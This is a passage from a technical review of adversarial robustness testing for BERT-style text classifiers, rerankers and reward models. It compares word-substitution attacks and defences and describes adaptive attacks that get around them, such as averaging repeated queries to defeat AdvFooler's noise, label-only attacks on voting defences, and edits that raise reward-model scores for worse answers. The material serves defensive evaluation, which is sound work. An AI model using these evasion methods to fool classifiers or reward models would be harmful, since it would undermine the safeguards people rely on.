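1. It attacks 10 per cent of the training texts once, at the start, and stores the altered versions. For film reviews, this gives about 850 altered texts.
2. It passes batches of original and altered texts through the model and measures the distance between the two sets of summaries.
3. It adjusts the model to reduce both the ordinary classification error on original texts and this distance.

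The loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + \lambda \left\lVert \mathbb{E}[\varphi(h)] - \mathbb{E}[\varphi(\hat{h})] \right\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the summary of an original text, $\hat{h}$ is that of an altered one, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy. If $\varphi$ left the summaries unchanged, the term would compare only their averages. Formento and colleagues use a kernel, which also picks up differences in how the summaries are spread out.

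In the settings Formento and colleagues list, the classification error on altered texts has a weight of zero, so the model isn't trained to label a review as negative when "engineered" replaces "contrived". From the altered reviews, it learns only to place them, as a group, where the original reviews lie. If different word sources shift reviews away from the original clusters in similar ways, learning to undo the shift from one source should help with the others. Formento and colleagues explain their results in much the same way.

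The method calculates the distance without using the labels, so the distance could be small even if altered negative reviews ended up among positive originals. The paper acknowledges this weakness.

### The matrix for film reviews

The four training attacks differ only in their word source. They use the same search, the same limit of 50 candidates per word and the same sentence-similarity limit. The column heading for TextBugger names only its word-replacement step, which suggests that the character edits were switched off. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack in per cent, with matched cells in bold. The last row is in percentage points.

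| Source used in training | WordNet (PWWS) | BERT (BERT-Attack) | Counter-fitted (TextFooler) | GloVe (TextBugger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| WordNet | **37.0** | 45.8 | 38.2 | 28.2 |
| BERT | 38.2 | **46.6** | 40.0 | 29.4 |
| Counter-fitted | 37.8 | 44.6 | **39.0** | 28.6 |
| GloVe | 37.4 | 47.6 | 39.4 | **28.8** |
| Matched minus average unmatched | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

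The robustness gains range from 12.0 to 26.2 points and barely depend on the training source. A model trained with WordNet gains 24.4 points under TextFooler, compared with 25.2 for a model trained with TextFooler's own counter-fitted neighbours. Each cell has 500 texts, so the largest advantage or disadvantage from training on the attack's own word source, 0.8 points, amounts to four texts.

This is strong evidence that a defence can do well without the attacker's words. SAFER, DNE and ASCC lost between 11 and 16 points under TextFooler when Li, Xu and colleagues took away the attacker's synonyms, while SemRoDe loses nothing on average. Overlap between the lists is an unlikely explanation, since WordNet and the counter-fitted vectors usually suggest different replacements for the same word. Training on TextFooler examples also helped against edits that need no replacement words, raising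 accuracy from 48.0 to 58.8 per cent under character insertions and from 36.0 to 51.0 per cent under punctuation insertions.

SemRoDe's results probably differ from those of the other three defences because it uses its training words differently. SAFER, DNE and ASCC try to make the model stable across a declared list of words, and protect against words outside the list only indirectly. SemRoDe uses the altered texts as a sample of what attacks do to BERT's summaries. But the two experiments also used different datasets and training recipes, so the comparison can't prove this explanation.

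The choice of distance matters too. Formento and colleagues tried several, always training with TextFooler examples. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Distance | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 16.6 | 12.0 | 25.2 | 22.8 |
| Optimal transport | 16.2 | 3.0 | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| CORAL | 5.8 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 4.4 |

Optimal transport measures the least effort needed to turn one set of summaries into the other, and CORAL compares how features vary together within each set. Optimal transport gives almost as large a gain under PWWS as the maximum mean discrepancy does, but its gain under BERT-Attack nearly disappears. Aligning original and altered texts therefore doesn't guarantee similar protection against every source. Formento and colleagues also found optimal transport unstable to train, which may explain some of its uneven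 results.

Training SemRoDe on texts with random replacements that no attack had selected would be a useful control for interpreting the main matrix. If the gains stayed the same, neither the word source nor the attack would matter much, and the benefit would come from the alignment itself. SemRoDe's gains do shrink under some other search methods, so a defence that doesn't depend on the word source may still depend on other parts of the attack.

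### Other datasets and a failed row

The AG News results show why the average over columns is useful. BERT trained with WordNet did badly even against the matched attack, PWWS, where its accuracy was 45.0 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent for the undefended model. The models trained with the other three sources reached between 75.4 and 77.0 per cent under the same attack.

This one poor model distorts all four columns. The matched advantage is −31.0 points for WordNet, 9.7 for BERT, 12.5 for the counter-fitted vectors and 9.5 for GloVe, an average of only 0.2 points. Leaving out the WordNet column but keeping the WordNet-trained model would raise the average to about 10 points.

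The next table gives this average for each model and dataset, calculated from the accuracies that Formento and colleagues report. SST-2 is another collection of film-review sentences.

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| AG News | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| SST-2 | −1.4 | 0.7 |

None of the six averages shows a sizeable advantage for training on the same word source that the attack uses. Some training sources still worked better than others. On SST-2, BERT trained with GloVe words had only 18.6 per cent accuracy under the GloVe attack, while the models trained with other sources had between 25.0 and 33.2 per cent. This difference matters to a developer choosing a training source, but it comes from the quality of the training examples, not from shared words.

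Two of the published RoBERTa results for film reviews look swapped. The model trained with BERT-Attack has 46.2 per cent accuracy under TextFooler and 56.4 under TextBugger. The other three defended models have about 55 per cent under TextFooler and 43 under TextBugger, so swapping the two figures would bring them into line with the rest. The same pattern appears on AG News. Both cells are unmatched, so the swap wouldn't affect the averages above, but it would change the matched advantage in the TextFooler column for film reviews from 2.4 points to −1.0.

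### A2T under four attacks

The results for A2T are less encouraging. Yoo and Qi's *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) claims that A2T improves robustness against several types of attack. Formento and colleagues later tested it on BERT with the same four attacks they used for SemRoDe. The table shows the gains on AG News in percentage points.

| Defence | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
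|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 1.8 | −0.6 | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| SemRoDe, trained with TextFooler | 20.8 | 26.8 | 39.0 | 32.8 |

A2T uses counter-fitted neighbours by default, and Formento and colleagues kept its original implementation, so TextFooler was probably the matched attack. A2T gained a fair amount against TextFooler and almost nothing against the other attacks. An evaluator would expect this result if the defence had learned mainly the attacker's words.

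But undefended BERT also had its lowest accuracy under TextFooler, which left more room for improvement. SemRoDe's gain was also largest there, though its other gains were substantial. With RoBERTa, A2T also gained about 11 points under PWWS, which shared words alone don't easily explain. On film reviews, A2T gave BERT no gain under any of the four attacks. Training a second A2T model with words proposed by BERT would help show whether the advantage comes from matching word sources or from a general difference between the attacks.

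### Leaving one source out

A developer who wants a robust product would train with every available source, not just one. Leave-one-source-out testing is closer to that situation. The evaluator trains one model on all the sources and another on all but source $a$, then attacks both with $a$. The cost of not having the source is

$$L_a = A_{\text{all},a} - A_{\text{all except }a,\,a}$$

The two training sets should contain the same number of altered texts, or the model trained on all the sources may do better because it saw more examples. The evaluator repeats the test with each source left out in turn. A small $L_a$ means the other sources together prepared the model well for $a$, but it doesn't show that any one of them would have been enough.

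In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained one BERT spam filter on examples from nine attacks and another on only two of these, which insert random letters or invisible characters. The table shows the percentage of altered spam messages that each filter caught, for four of the seven attacks left out of the second filter's training. The last column gives the second filter's gain as a share of the first's.

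| Attack | Undefended | Trained on two attacks | Trained on all nine | Gap | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 | 2.3 | 50% |
| Word replacement | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | −0.3 | All |
| Reordering | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 | 4.0 | 66% |
| Lookalike characters | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 19.8 | 66% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers almost completely to similar attacks and much less well to lookalike characters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a". This is correct in percentage points, as the largest gap across the five attacks they class as similar is 2.3 points. But undefended BERT already caught between 94 and 97 per cent of the messages altered by those attacks, so a large gap was hardly possible. The filter trained on two attacks achieved a larger share of the available gain against lookalike characters than against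 extra spaces.

The study provides little evidence about synonyms. Its only word-replacement attack uses neighbours in a set of word vectors, and Salman and colleagues group it with attacks that insert or delete letters. Undefended BERT caught 97.2 per cent of the messages altered by this attack, so a defence could add at most 2.8 percentage points. Salman and colleagues also tested the filter trained on all nine attacks with examples they had generated earlier, so its results don't show how well it would withstand a new search for adversarial examples.

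They tested whether the attacks could work in practice by sending altered messages between real phones. The lookalike and invisible characters arrived intact, but the control characters needed for reordering did not. The 4.0-point gap for reordering therefore matters little for SMS, but a filter for another channel might still face that attack.

### When word swaps and inserted text call for different training

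In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that transfer could be much more uneven than in the SemRoDe matrix. They studied models that score text instead of classifying it, including reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. In most of their attacks on reward models, the attacker edits a worse answer until it scores higher than the better one.

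One attack, HotFlip, uses the model's gradients to choose replacement words or word fragments from the model's vocabulary. Another takes replacements from ModernBERT, a masked language model that none of the training methods used. A third inserts an unrelated sentence into the better answer and succeeds if the score rises. The table gives attack success rates against the reward model in per cent, with the average number of edits in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 edits, the maximum.

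| Training | HotFlip | ModernBERT's words | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 2.33 |
| HotFlip examples | 68.3 (258) | 97.0 (76) | 2.04 |
| Inserted sentences | 92.0 (142) | 97.7 (74) | 0.03 |
| Combined methods | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) | 0.03 |

Training on HotFlip examples lowered HotFlip's success rate by 27.0 points, but lowered the success rate of the attack with ModernBERT's words by only 2.3 points. Success rates alone understate the transfer, because the attacker had so many attempts that nearly every attack succeeded. Tamber and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the number of edits. After the training, HotFlip needed 2.8 times as many edits and the attack with ModernBERT's words needed 1.6 times as many, so the training did help against words from another source, though considerably less.

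No model in the study trained on ModernBERT's words, so the weaker result could reflect either unfamiliar words or a stronger attack. The HotFlip column gives a clearer comparison. HotFlip succeeded 68.3 per cent of the time against the matched model and between 88.0 and 94.0 per cent against models trained with any other single method. The SemRoDe averages show no matched advantage this large. But the training methods differed in far more than their replacement words, and the edits in these attacks didn't have to be synonyms, because a worse answer normally remains worse however its wording changes.

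Robustness to word swaps gave models little protection against inserted text. With rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, inserting a sentence raised the score of a relevant passage in 21.1 per cent of cases without adversarial training and in 21.8 per cent after HotFlip training. Training on inserted sentences cut this to 0.2 per cent, but HotFlip's success rate rose from 97.9 to 100 per cent. But for reward models, training on inserted sentences made attacks with ModernBERT's words take almost as much work as HotFlip training did, so a matrix for one kind of model may not predict the results for another.

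### Large language models as a held-out source

A large language model can suggest replacements that fit a particular sentence, without a fixed synonym list. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) compares its own attack with an earlier one that uses this approach, "Self-Fool Word Sub". The attacker asks a language model to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning, then asks it to classify the result, and tries up to 20 times. TextHoaxer, another attack in the comparison, uses counter-fitted vectors, so its replacements would overlap with those used in many existing defences.

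Self-Fool would need some changes to work well as a column in a matrix. The model under attack also supplies the replacement words, so attacking a different model changes the word source. Self-Fool also rewrites the text from scratch on each attempt instead of searching word by word. If it fooled a defended classifier less often than TextFooler did, its weaker search could be the reason rather than its choice of words.

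An evaluator can avoid both problems by using the language model only to supply candidates:

1. Choose one language model and use it for every classifier in the matrix.
2. For each test text, ask it for replacements for each word in context, and store the answers with the prompt and the model version.
3. Run the same search on these lists as on the WordNet, counter-fitted and BERT lists, with the same number of candidates and the same filters.

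A language model used as the attacker's word source may still suggest words from the defender's lists, because it learned from text that includes dictionaries and thesauruses, and because any good source will suggest "commend" for "recommend". The model is independent enough for this test if it had no part in building or training the defence, received no synonym lists in its prompt, and offers many successful replacements that are missing from the defender's lists. The evaluator can check the last condition with the weighted coverage described earlier.

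Filters need the same check, because a filter based on the defender's word vectors could turn the test back into a matched attack. An evaluator who needs to filter for meaning could use human judgements or a model that the defence did not use.

The matrix should also include a row trained with the language model's words. Without it, a low score in the new column might mean either that the defences had never seen those words or that the attack is hard to resist even with preparation. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition to detect machine-written text, shows that the second can happen. Participants had the code that generated the attacks, yet the synonym and paraphrase attacks remained among the hardest, with scores of 61.3 and 60.6 per cent.

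Training on a language model's ordinary paraphrases may not be enough for that row. Tamber and colleagues generated paraphrases with Gemma 3, a large language model, and trained their scoring models to give each paraphrase the same score as the original. For the reward model, HotFlip's success rate fell only from 95.3 to 94.0 per cent, and the success rate with ModernBERT's words fell only from 99.3 to 98.7 per cent. These paraphrases were not chosen to fool the model, whereas SemRoDe trained on texts that an attack had selected to lower the model's confidence. For a fair comparison with the other rows, the evaluator should run the same attack search on the language model's suggestions and train on the examples it finds.

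## Separating the word source from the search method and test-time defences

The four attacks in the SemRoDe matrix use different replacement words but share a search method and a sentence-similarity filter. All four first rank the words of a text by importance. A defence that only disrupted this ranking could do well against all four attacks without being any more robust to new replacement words.

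AdvFooler, a defence of roughly this kind, adds a little random noise to the input of every layer at test time (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023, *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*). It needs no training and no synonym list. On IMDB it raised BERT's accuracy by 37.2 percentage points under TextFooler, 33.2 under TextBugger and 31.8 under BERT-Attack. Much of the benefit seems to come from misleading the attacker about which words matter. In one news item, the noise changed the top-ranked word from "Airlines" to "Yesterday". An evaluator who varied only the word source might take the gains as evidence that the model had become robust to rewording in general.

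### Changing one component at a time

*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) compares search algorithms while keeping the search space the same, and also while giving each algorithm the same query budget. An evaluator can test a defence in a similar way:

1. Write the attack down as separate components: the word source, the number of candidates, the filters, the search method (including any ranking), the query limit, and the output that the attacker sees, which may be scores or only labels.
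2. Run this reference attack on the undefended and defended models and calculate the robustness gain.
3. Change one component, rerun the attack on both models and calculate the gain again.
4. Restore that component before changing the next.
5. Finish by changing several components together, because a defence may withstand each change alone and fail against the combination.

Both models need a new run each time because most changes also make the attack stronger or weaker. Against a weak attack, even a good defence can gain only a few points. It therefore helps to divide the gain by the damage, meaning the accuracy that the attack takes from the undefended model:

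$$\text{share of damage prevented} = \frac{\text{robustness gain}}{\text{accuracy on unaltered texts} - \text{accuracy under attack}}$$

Both terms in the denominator refer to the undefended model.

The augmentation experiment of Hauser and colleagues illustrates the difference. They attacked the same kind of augmented model with TextFooler under three versions of the sentence-similarity filter. On AG News, augmentation lowered the attack's success rate by 33 percentage points with no filter and by 9 points with a filter that always compared the text with the original. But it prevented similar shares of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, 37 per cent without the filter and 35 per cent with it. The stricter filter weakened the attack but made augmentation only slightly less effective against the remaining attacks.

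### What SemRoDe's gain depends on

Formento and colleagues varied several parts of the attack on film reviews, using BERT and a SemRoDe model trained on TextFooler examples throughout. The first row is the reference attack. Accuracies are in per cent and gains in percentage points.

| Change to the attack | Undefended | Defended | Gain | Share of damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 39.4 | 25.6 | 35% |
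| 100 candidates instead of 50 | 12.0 | 32.6 | 20.6 | 28% |
| Sentence similarity of at least 0.92 | 40.4 | 54.2 | 13.8 | 30% |
| Sentence similarity of at least 0.96 | 62.2 | 70.4 | 8.2 | 34% |
| Ordinary greedy search | 10.2 | 27.4 | 17.2 | 23% |
| Beam search | 15.6 | 28.2 | 12.6 | 18% |
| Words chosen with the model's gradients | 55.6 | 67.6 | 12.0 | 39% |
| Character insertions | 48.0 | 58.8 | 10.8 | 28% |
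| Punctuation insertions | 36.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 30% |

**More candidates.** The drop with 100 candidates suggests that part of the gain depended on the original 50. Using 100 candidates also raises the query limit, which Formento and colleagues set at the number of words in the text times the number of candidates. This probably matters little here, because the reference attack tries each candidate at most once and so rarely needs more queries than the limit allows.

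With a stricter filter, the gain shrinks from 25.6 to 8.2 points because, as in the AG News experiment, there is less damage to prevent. The share of damage prevented stays close to a third.

SemRoDe's gain falls to half its original size when the attack uses beam search, although the replacement words still come from TextFooler's counter-fitted vectors. The reference attack ranks the words in the text once and then works down the list. Ordinary greedy search skips the ranking and, at every step, tries every replacement for every word and keeps the most harmful one. Beam search does the same for several partly altered versions of the text at once.

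SemRoDe's gain must depend partly on the search that produced its training examples, because a difference in attack strength can't explain this result. Beam search is slightly weaker than the reference attack against the undefended model, leaving it with 15.6 per cent accuracy instead of 13.8, but much stronger against the defended one. The training examples all change the words ranked first, whereas the other searches can change any word. Formento and colleagues concede "a significant drop in robust accuracy" and suggest training on substitutions in more varied positions and orders. Particle swarm seems to have been an exception, with a gain of 25.0 points.

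Beam search did less damage to the undefended model than ordinary greedy search, even though it explores more versions. The query limit may be the reason. If the usual limit of 50 queries per word applied, a single step of greedy search could use them all unless the filters had already removed most candidates, and beam search would run out even sooner. An evaluator who changes the search method should report results with the same query limit for every method, and again with a much higher one.

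Training on the attacker's own words brought no advantage in the source matrix, but every cell used the ranked greedy search in both training and testing. A model trained on WordNet words might do worse against an attack that combines counter-fitted words with beam search, which the matrix does not cover.

Shared synonyms can't explain SemRoDe's gains against inserted characters and punctuation marks, because these attacks use no replacement words. Formento and colleagues also tested ordinary adversarial training, which uses TextFooler examples without SemRoDe's alignment step. That model scored 45.8 per cent under character insertions and 34.6 per cent under punctuation insertions, both slightly worse than the undefended model. SemRoDe's gain is therefore more likely to come from aligning original and altered texts than from the examples. Part of the gain may still depend on the ranked search,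 which the insertion attacks apparently kept, since Formento and colleagues introduced the other searches only in the next round of tests.

The 14.8-point difference between the gains of 10.8 and 25.6 points should not be attributed entirely to vocabulary. Character insertions are a weaker attack to begin with, and the shares of damage prevented, 28 and 35 per cent, are much closer than the gains.

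### Stored examples and new attacks

A search method can adapt to a defence only if the evaluator runs it against that defence. Many evaluations attack one undefended model, store the altered texts and test every defended model on them. In the earlier result from Alzantot and colleagues, the retrained model resisted stored examples but not a fresh attack, which suggests that reusing stored texts is unreliable.

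Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, measured how misleading it can be. They attacked a BERT classifier, stored the results, and then trained BERT again on the same data with a different random seed and no defence. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Collection and model | PWWS, stored | PWWS, rerun | TextFooler, stored | TextFooler, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
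| SST-2, original model | 19.2 | 19.2 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| SST-2, new seed | 45.0 | 18.7 | 45.4 | 3.5 |
| IMDB, original model | 23.4 | 23.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| IMDB, new seed | 69.9 | 25.6 | 76.6 | 1.6 |

On IMDB, a model trained with a new seed appears to gain 73 points under TextFooler, but when the attack is rerun against the new model, it does slightly worse than the old one. A second new seed gave similar results, as did RoBERTa. The search stops as soon as it has pushed a text just over one model's decision boundary, and another model's boundary lies in a slightly different place.

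Stored examples are still useful for representing an attacker who can't query the defended system and has to prepare texts on a substitute. The defence should then be compared with a newly trained undefended model, not with the one that supplied the examples. Suppose a defence reaches 50 per cent on the stored PWWS examples for SST-2. It would appear to gain 31 points over the supplying model's 19.2 per cent, but retraining the undefended model with a new seed would provide about 26 of those points.

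Si and colleagues had to email some researchers to find out which kind of test they had run, because published papers don't always make this clear. They found that augmented models also did well on stored examples and poorly when the attack was rerun, and concluded that ordinary augmentation is ineffective against a new attack. Their own results are more mixed. With RoBERTa on AG News, augmentation raised accuracy under a rerun PWWS attack from 47.5 to 67.0 per cent, while on IMDB accuracy fell from 28.1 to 24.8 per cent.

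Rerunning the attack does not remove a shared word source. Si and colleagues ran matched tests, in which they trained each augmented model on examples from the same attack they later tested it with. They also tried mixup, which blends the internal representations and labels of pairs of training texts and can work without any replacement words. For RoBERTa on IMDB under TextFooler, augmentation alone gained 6.2 points, mixup alone 14.8 and the two together 45.5. The combined gain is more than twice the sum of the separate gains, so separate tests of a defence's parts can't always show how well they will work together.

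### Replacing words again at test time

Hauser and colleagues added a second step to their augmentation that changes the input before classification. The system makes eight copies of the text. In each copy it picks 40 per cent of the words at random, leaving out stop words, and replaces each with a random neighbour from the counter-fitted embeddings whose cosine similarity is above the attack's own threshold. It adds up the model's scores over the copies and returns the label with the highest total.

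With both steps, the success rates of TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack fell below 5 per cent on both collections. The next table shows results for each step separately, in per cent, for TextFooler on AG News.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered texts | TextFooler success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 85.0 |
| Augmentation | 94.8 | 52.4 |
| Replacement step | 87.9 | 10.3 |
| Both | 93.8 | 3.9 |

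The replacement step accounts for most of the drop, while augmentation mainly keeps it from harming accuracy on unaltered texts. But the rows come from two kinds of test. For the first two, Hauser and colleagues had TextFooler search against the model they were scoring. For the last two, they passed the successful examples from those attacks through the replacement step. The step restored the correct label for 92.5 per cent of the examples that had fooled the augmented model, which leaves 7.5 per cent of 52.4, or 3.9.

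The figures below 5 per cent are therefore results on stored examples, which are easy to disturb. Hiding 5 per cent of the words at random, with no synonyms involved, restored the correct label for 63 per cent of the successful examples on AG News, averaged over the three attacks. Random replacement restored about 83 per cent. The replacement step shares its word source with TextFooler, but it could probably achieve most of its effect without any synonym list.

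The main caveat, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge, is that a real attacker would query the system with the replacement step in place. They leave that test to future work, but expect the attack to remain difficult because random replacement would make the search less useful. They may be right, but the result would then depend on how well the attacker copes with randomness.

### How votes hide the attacker's signal

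SAFER's accuracy under attack also depended heavily on a choice made at test time. SAFER classifies many randomly altered copies of a text, and it can then either add up the scores for each label or count one vote per copy. Li and colleagues tested both methods on AG News with the same synonym list. Accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8 per cent with summed scores and 78.6 per cent with votes, while accuracy on unaltered texts was 94.3 per cent either way.

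The 46.8-point difference is more than three times what SAFER gained from access to the attacker's synonym set. An invented example with 100 copies of a film review shows where the difference comes from. Before the attack, the correct label scores about 0.95 on every copy. The attacker replaces "contrived" with "engineered", and the scores fall to about 0.85. If the scores are summed, the attacker sees the drop, keeps the replacement and looks for another word to change. A few more replacements may push the average below 0.5.

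With votes, all 100 copies still choose the correct label after the first replacement, so the attacker concludes that the new word did nothing and gives up on that position. A text with four replacements might fool both systems, but an attack that relies on visible progress after each replacement won't find it against the voting system.

RanMASK, a defence that hides random words instead of replacing them, shows the same effect without any synonyms. When it hid 5 per cent of the words, switching from summed scores to votes raised accuracy under TextFooler from 21.5 to 68.6 per cent. When it hid 90 per cent, the switch raised accuracy only from 37.9 to 47.9 per cent. Copies with few hidden words nearly always agree, so the vote count barely changes when the attacker swaps a word. The copies probably disagree more often when most words are hidden, so changes in the count would give the attacker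 some guidance.

Li and colleagues consider it potentially unfair to compare voting systems with other defences, because there were few effective attacks on votes, so they recommend summed scores for research comparisons. This is sensible for comparing training methods, but less helpful to a developer who plans to deploy the votes, as in SAFER's original design. That developer should report summed scores as a diagnostic and test the voting system with an attack that needs only labels. Such an attack can start from a heavily altered text that the system already misclassifies, then move it back towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. SAFER's certificate doesn't depend on the attacker's search method, since it covers every combination of words in its table.

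### Attacking the whole system

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and attacks the system with the whole defence in place. Every query should pass through the same random replacements, noise and voting as a user's text, and the evaluator should score the same system that the attacker queried.

In a label-only test of AdvFooler, Hoang and colleagues report accuracies of 78.8, 83.3 and 85.7 per cent as noise increased, compared with 58.3 per cent for undefended BERT. During the attack, each query returned one noisy answer. Afterwards, they ran each text the attack had found through the model five times and took the most common label, to exclude texts that had fooled the model by luck. This is reasonable, but the attacker could have used the same check. An attack that submitted each text five times before accepting it would have discarded the lucky ones and kept searching.

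Repeated queries would also weaken AdvFooler's protection against attacks that use scores. Hoang and colleagues prove that, for small amounts of noise, the importance score that the attacker sees for a word is approximately the true score $I$ plus random error with mean zero and some variance $\sigma^2$. If the attacker repeats the measurement $k$ times with fresh noise and takes the average, then

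$$\bar{I} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(I, \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\right)$$

With 25 repeats, the typical error falls to one fifth, and the ranking should be close to the undefended model's. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who does this.

Their main experiments also limit the attacker to 50 queries per word. Twenty-five repeats would use about half of these before the attacker tried any replacement, so the limit protects the defence. A test of this attacker should therefore raise the query limit for both the defended and undefended models.

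## Checking that the replacement words are valid

The main objection to held-out tests is that the replacement words may change a text's correct label. When that happens, even an adaptive attack with unlimited queries gives little evidence about robustness. Suppose a defence trained on counter-fitted neighbours does well against TextFooler and badly against an attack that takes its words from BERT. The first score may have depended on shared words, but BERT also suggests words that fit the sentence and change its meaning. If the attack turns "a moving film" into "a boring film", a classifier that switches from positive to negative is right, and the switch is no evidence that the matched test overstated the defence's robustness.

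Invalid words can distort matched tests too. Learning odd pairs such as "toys" for "sets" can raise a defence's gain in a matched test, while in a held-out test the odd words are new to the model and can lower the gain. The difference between the two gains then looks larger than it is. The size of this distortion depends on how many invalid words each source supplies.

### Stricter filters and far fewer successful attacks

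In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the changes made by TextFooler and the genetic attack preserved the original meaning. They collected ten ratings for each text. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that they propose. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

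Morris and colleagues then used further ratings to set stricter filters. They chose a cut-off of 0.9 for counter-fitted cosine similarity after people judged word pairs at different similarity levels, and a cut-off of 0.98 for sentence similarity after people rated whole passages. They measured sentence similarity with a fine-tuned BERT encoder, so the 0.98 isn't comparable with TextFooler's original setting. They also added LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker. The table shows TextFooler against BERT before and after these changes. MNLI, like SNLI, is a collection of sentence pairs.

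| Collection | Meaning rating (1–5) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

Attack success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Some of the lost attacks may have been valid, because a strict filter also removes good replacements. Hauser and colleagues object that people accepted many words below these cut-offs. But an average rating of about 4 is possible even if raters rejected many of the texts. The true rate of valid successes could therefore be higher or lower than the new figures.

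The word cut-off reduced the attack's success more than the other filters did. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the strict sentence and grammar filters, success on IMDB rose back to 87.1 per cent. Without the sentence filter it was 45.0 per cent, and without the grammar check 15.0 per cent. Under the strict filters, replacing TextFooler's search with the genetic attack's search hardly changed the meaning rating (4.06 and 4.11), which suggests that validity depends more on the words and filters than on the search.

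They retrained BERT on either 7,382 film reviews altered by the original TextFooler or 825 altered by the strict version, then reran both attacks. Averaged over five random seeds, neither set of examples changed robustness significantly, which counts against the idea that training on odd replacement words always improves measured robustness.

### From single words to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues had people rate individual replacements, which makes it easier to compare word sources. For each attack, they collected ratings for 100 word pairs shown alone and another 100 shown in a short passage with the change highlighted. People rated each pair from 1 to 7, where 5 meant they "somewhat agree" that the change preserves the meaning.

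| Attack and word source | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, counter-fitted vectors | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS, WordNet | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack, BERT | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE, BERT | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS scored almost as well as TextFooler when people saw only the words, but much worse when they saw the words in context. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, and these are often related to the original word in a sense that the sentence doesn't use.

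Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every replacement is valid. If $q$ is the share of valid replacements and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words, then

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

Take TextFooler's $q$ of 0.24 and suppose that 10 per cent of attacks change one word, 20 per cent change two, 30 per cent change three and 40 per cent change five. These shares are invented. The sum is

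$$0.10(0.24) + 0.20(0.24)^2 + 0.30(0.24)^3 + 0.40(0.24)^5 \approx 0.040$$

About 4 per cent of these attacks would be valid, and nearly all of those change only one or two words. Using the real distribution of changes, Hauser and colleagues also estimated that about 4 per cent of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid. Their estimates were slightly lower for PWWS, below 2 per cent for BERT-Attack and around 1 per cent for BAE. They therefore claim that between 96 and 99 per cent of successful attacks were invalid.

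The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are valid or invalid independently of each other. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but argue that the assumption makes their estimates too generous. Most of the attacks choose the final replacement to keep the sentence as similar as possible to the original, so attacks that change few words benefit most. People are also probably less willing to accept several changes together than each one separately.

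But dependence can also make the share of valid attacks higher than the published estimate. Some texts may be full of plain words with good synonyms, while others contain names and technical terms that have none. In the extreme case, 24 per cent of texts would have only valid replacements and the rest only invalid ones, so 24 per cent of TextFooler's attacks would be valid, six times the published estimate. If short and long attacks have the same share of valid words, the true figure can't be higher than that, because whenever all of a text's replacements are valid, the first one is too. Under this definition, at least three quarters of TextFooler's successes would still be invalid.

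The sample of 100 pairs is also small. If the measured share is 24 per cent, the true share could plausibly be roughly 16 to 32 per cent, so the result of the worked example could be between 2 and 6 per cent.

### A changed meaning can leave the label intact

A replacement word can change a sentence's meaning without changing its label. "Romantic" and "sappy" mean different things, but the rest of a review may make it clearly positive with either word. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) therefore asked about meaning and label separately in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* Their 378 participants first labelled altered reviews as positive or negative without seeing the originals. They then compared other altered reviews with the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning was preserved.

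The study covered nine attacks from TextAttack. The table groups them by word source.

| Word source | Attacks | Labelled correctly | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | TextFooler, Kuleshov, two later versions of the genetic attack | 84.2–87.5% | 2.09–2.67 |
| WordNet | PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| HowNet | Particle-swarm attack | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| Masked language model | BERT-Attack, BAE, CLARE | 55.4–71.1% | 1.70–2.07 |
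| None (unaltered reviews) | – | 88.8% | – |

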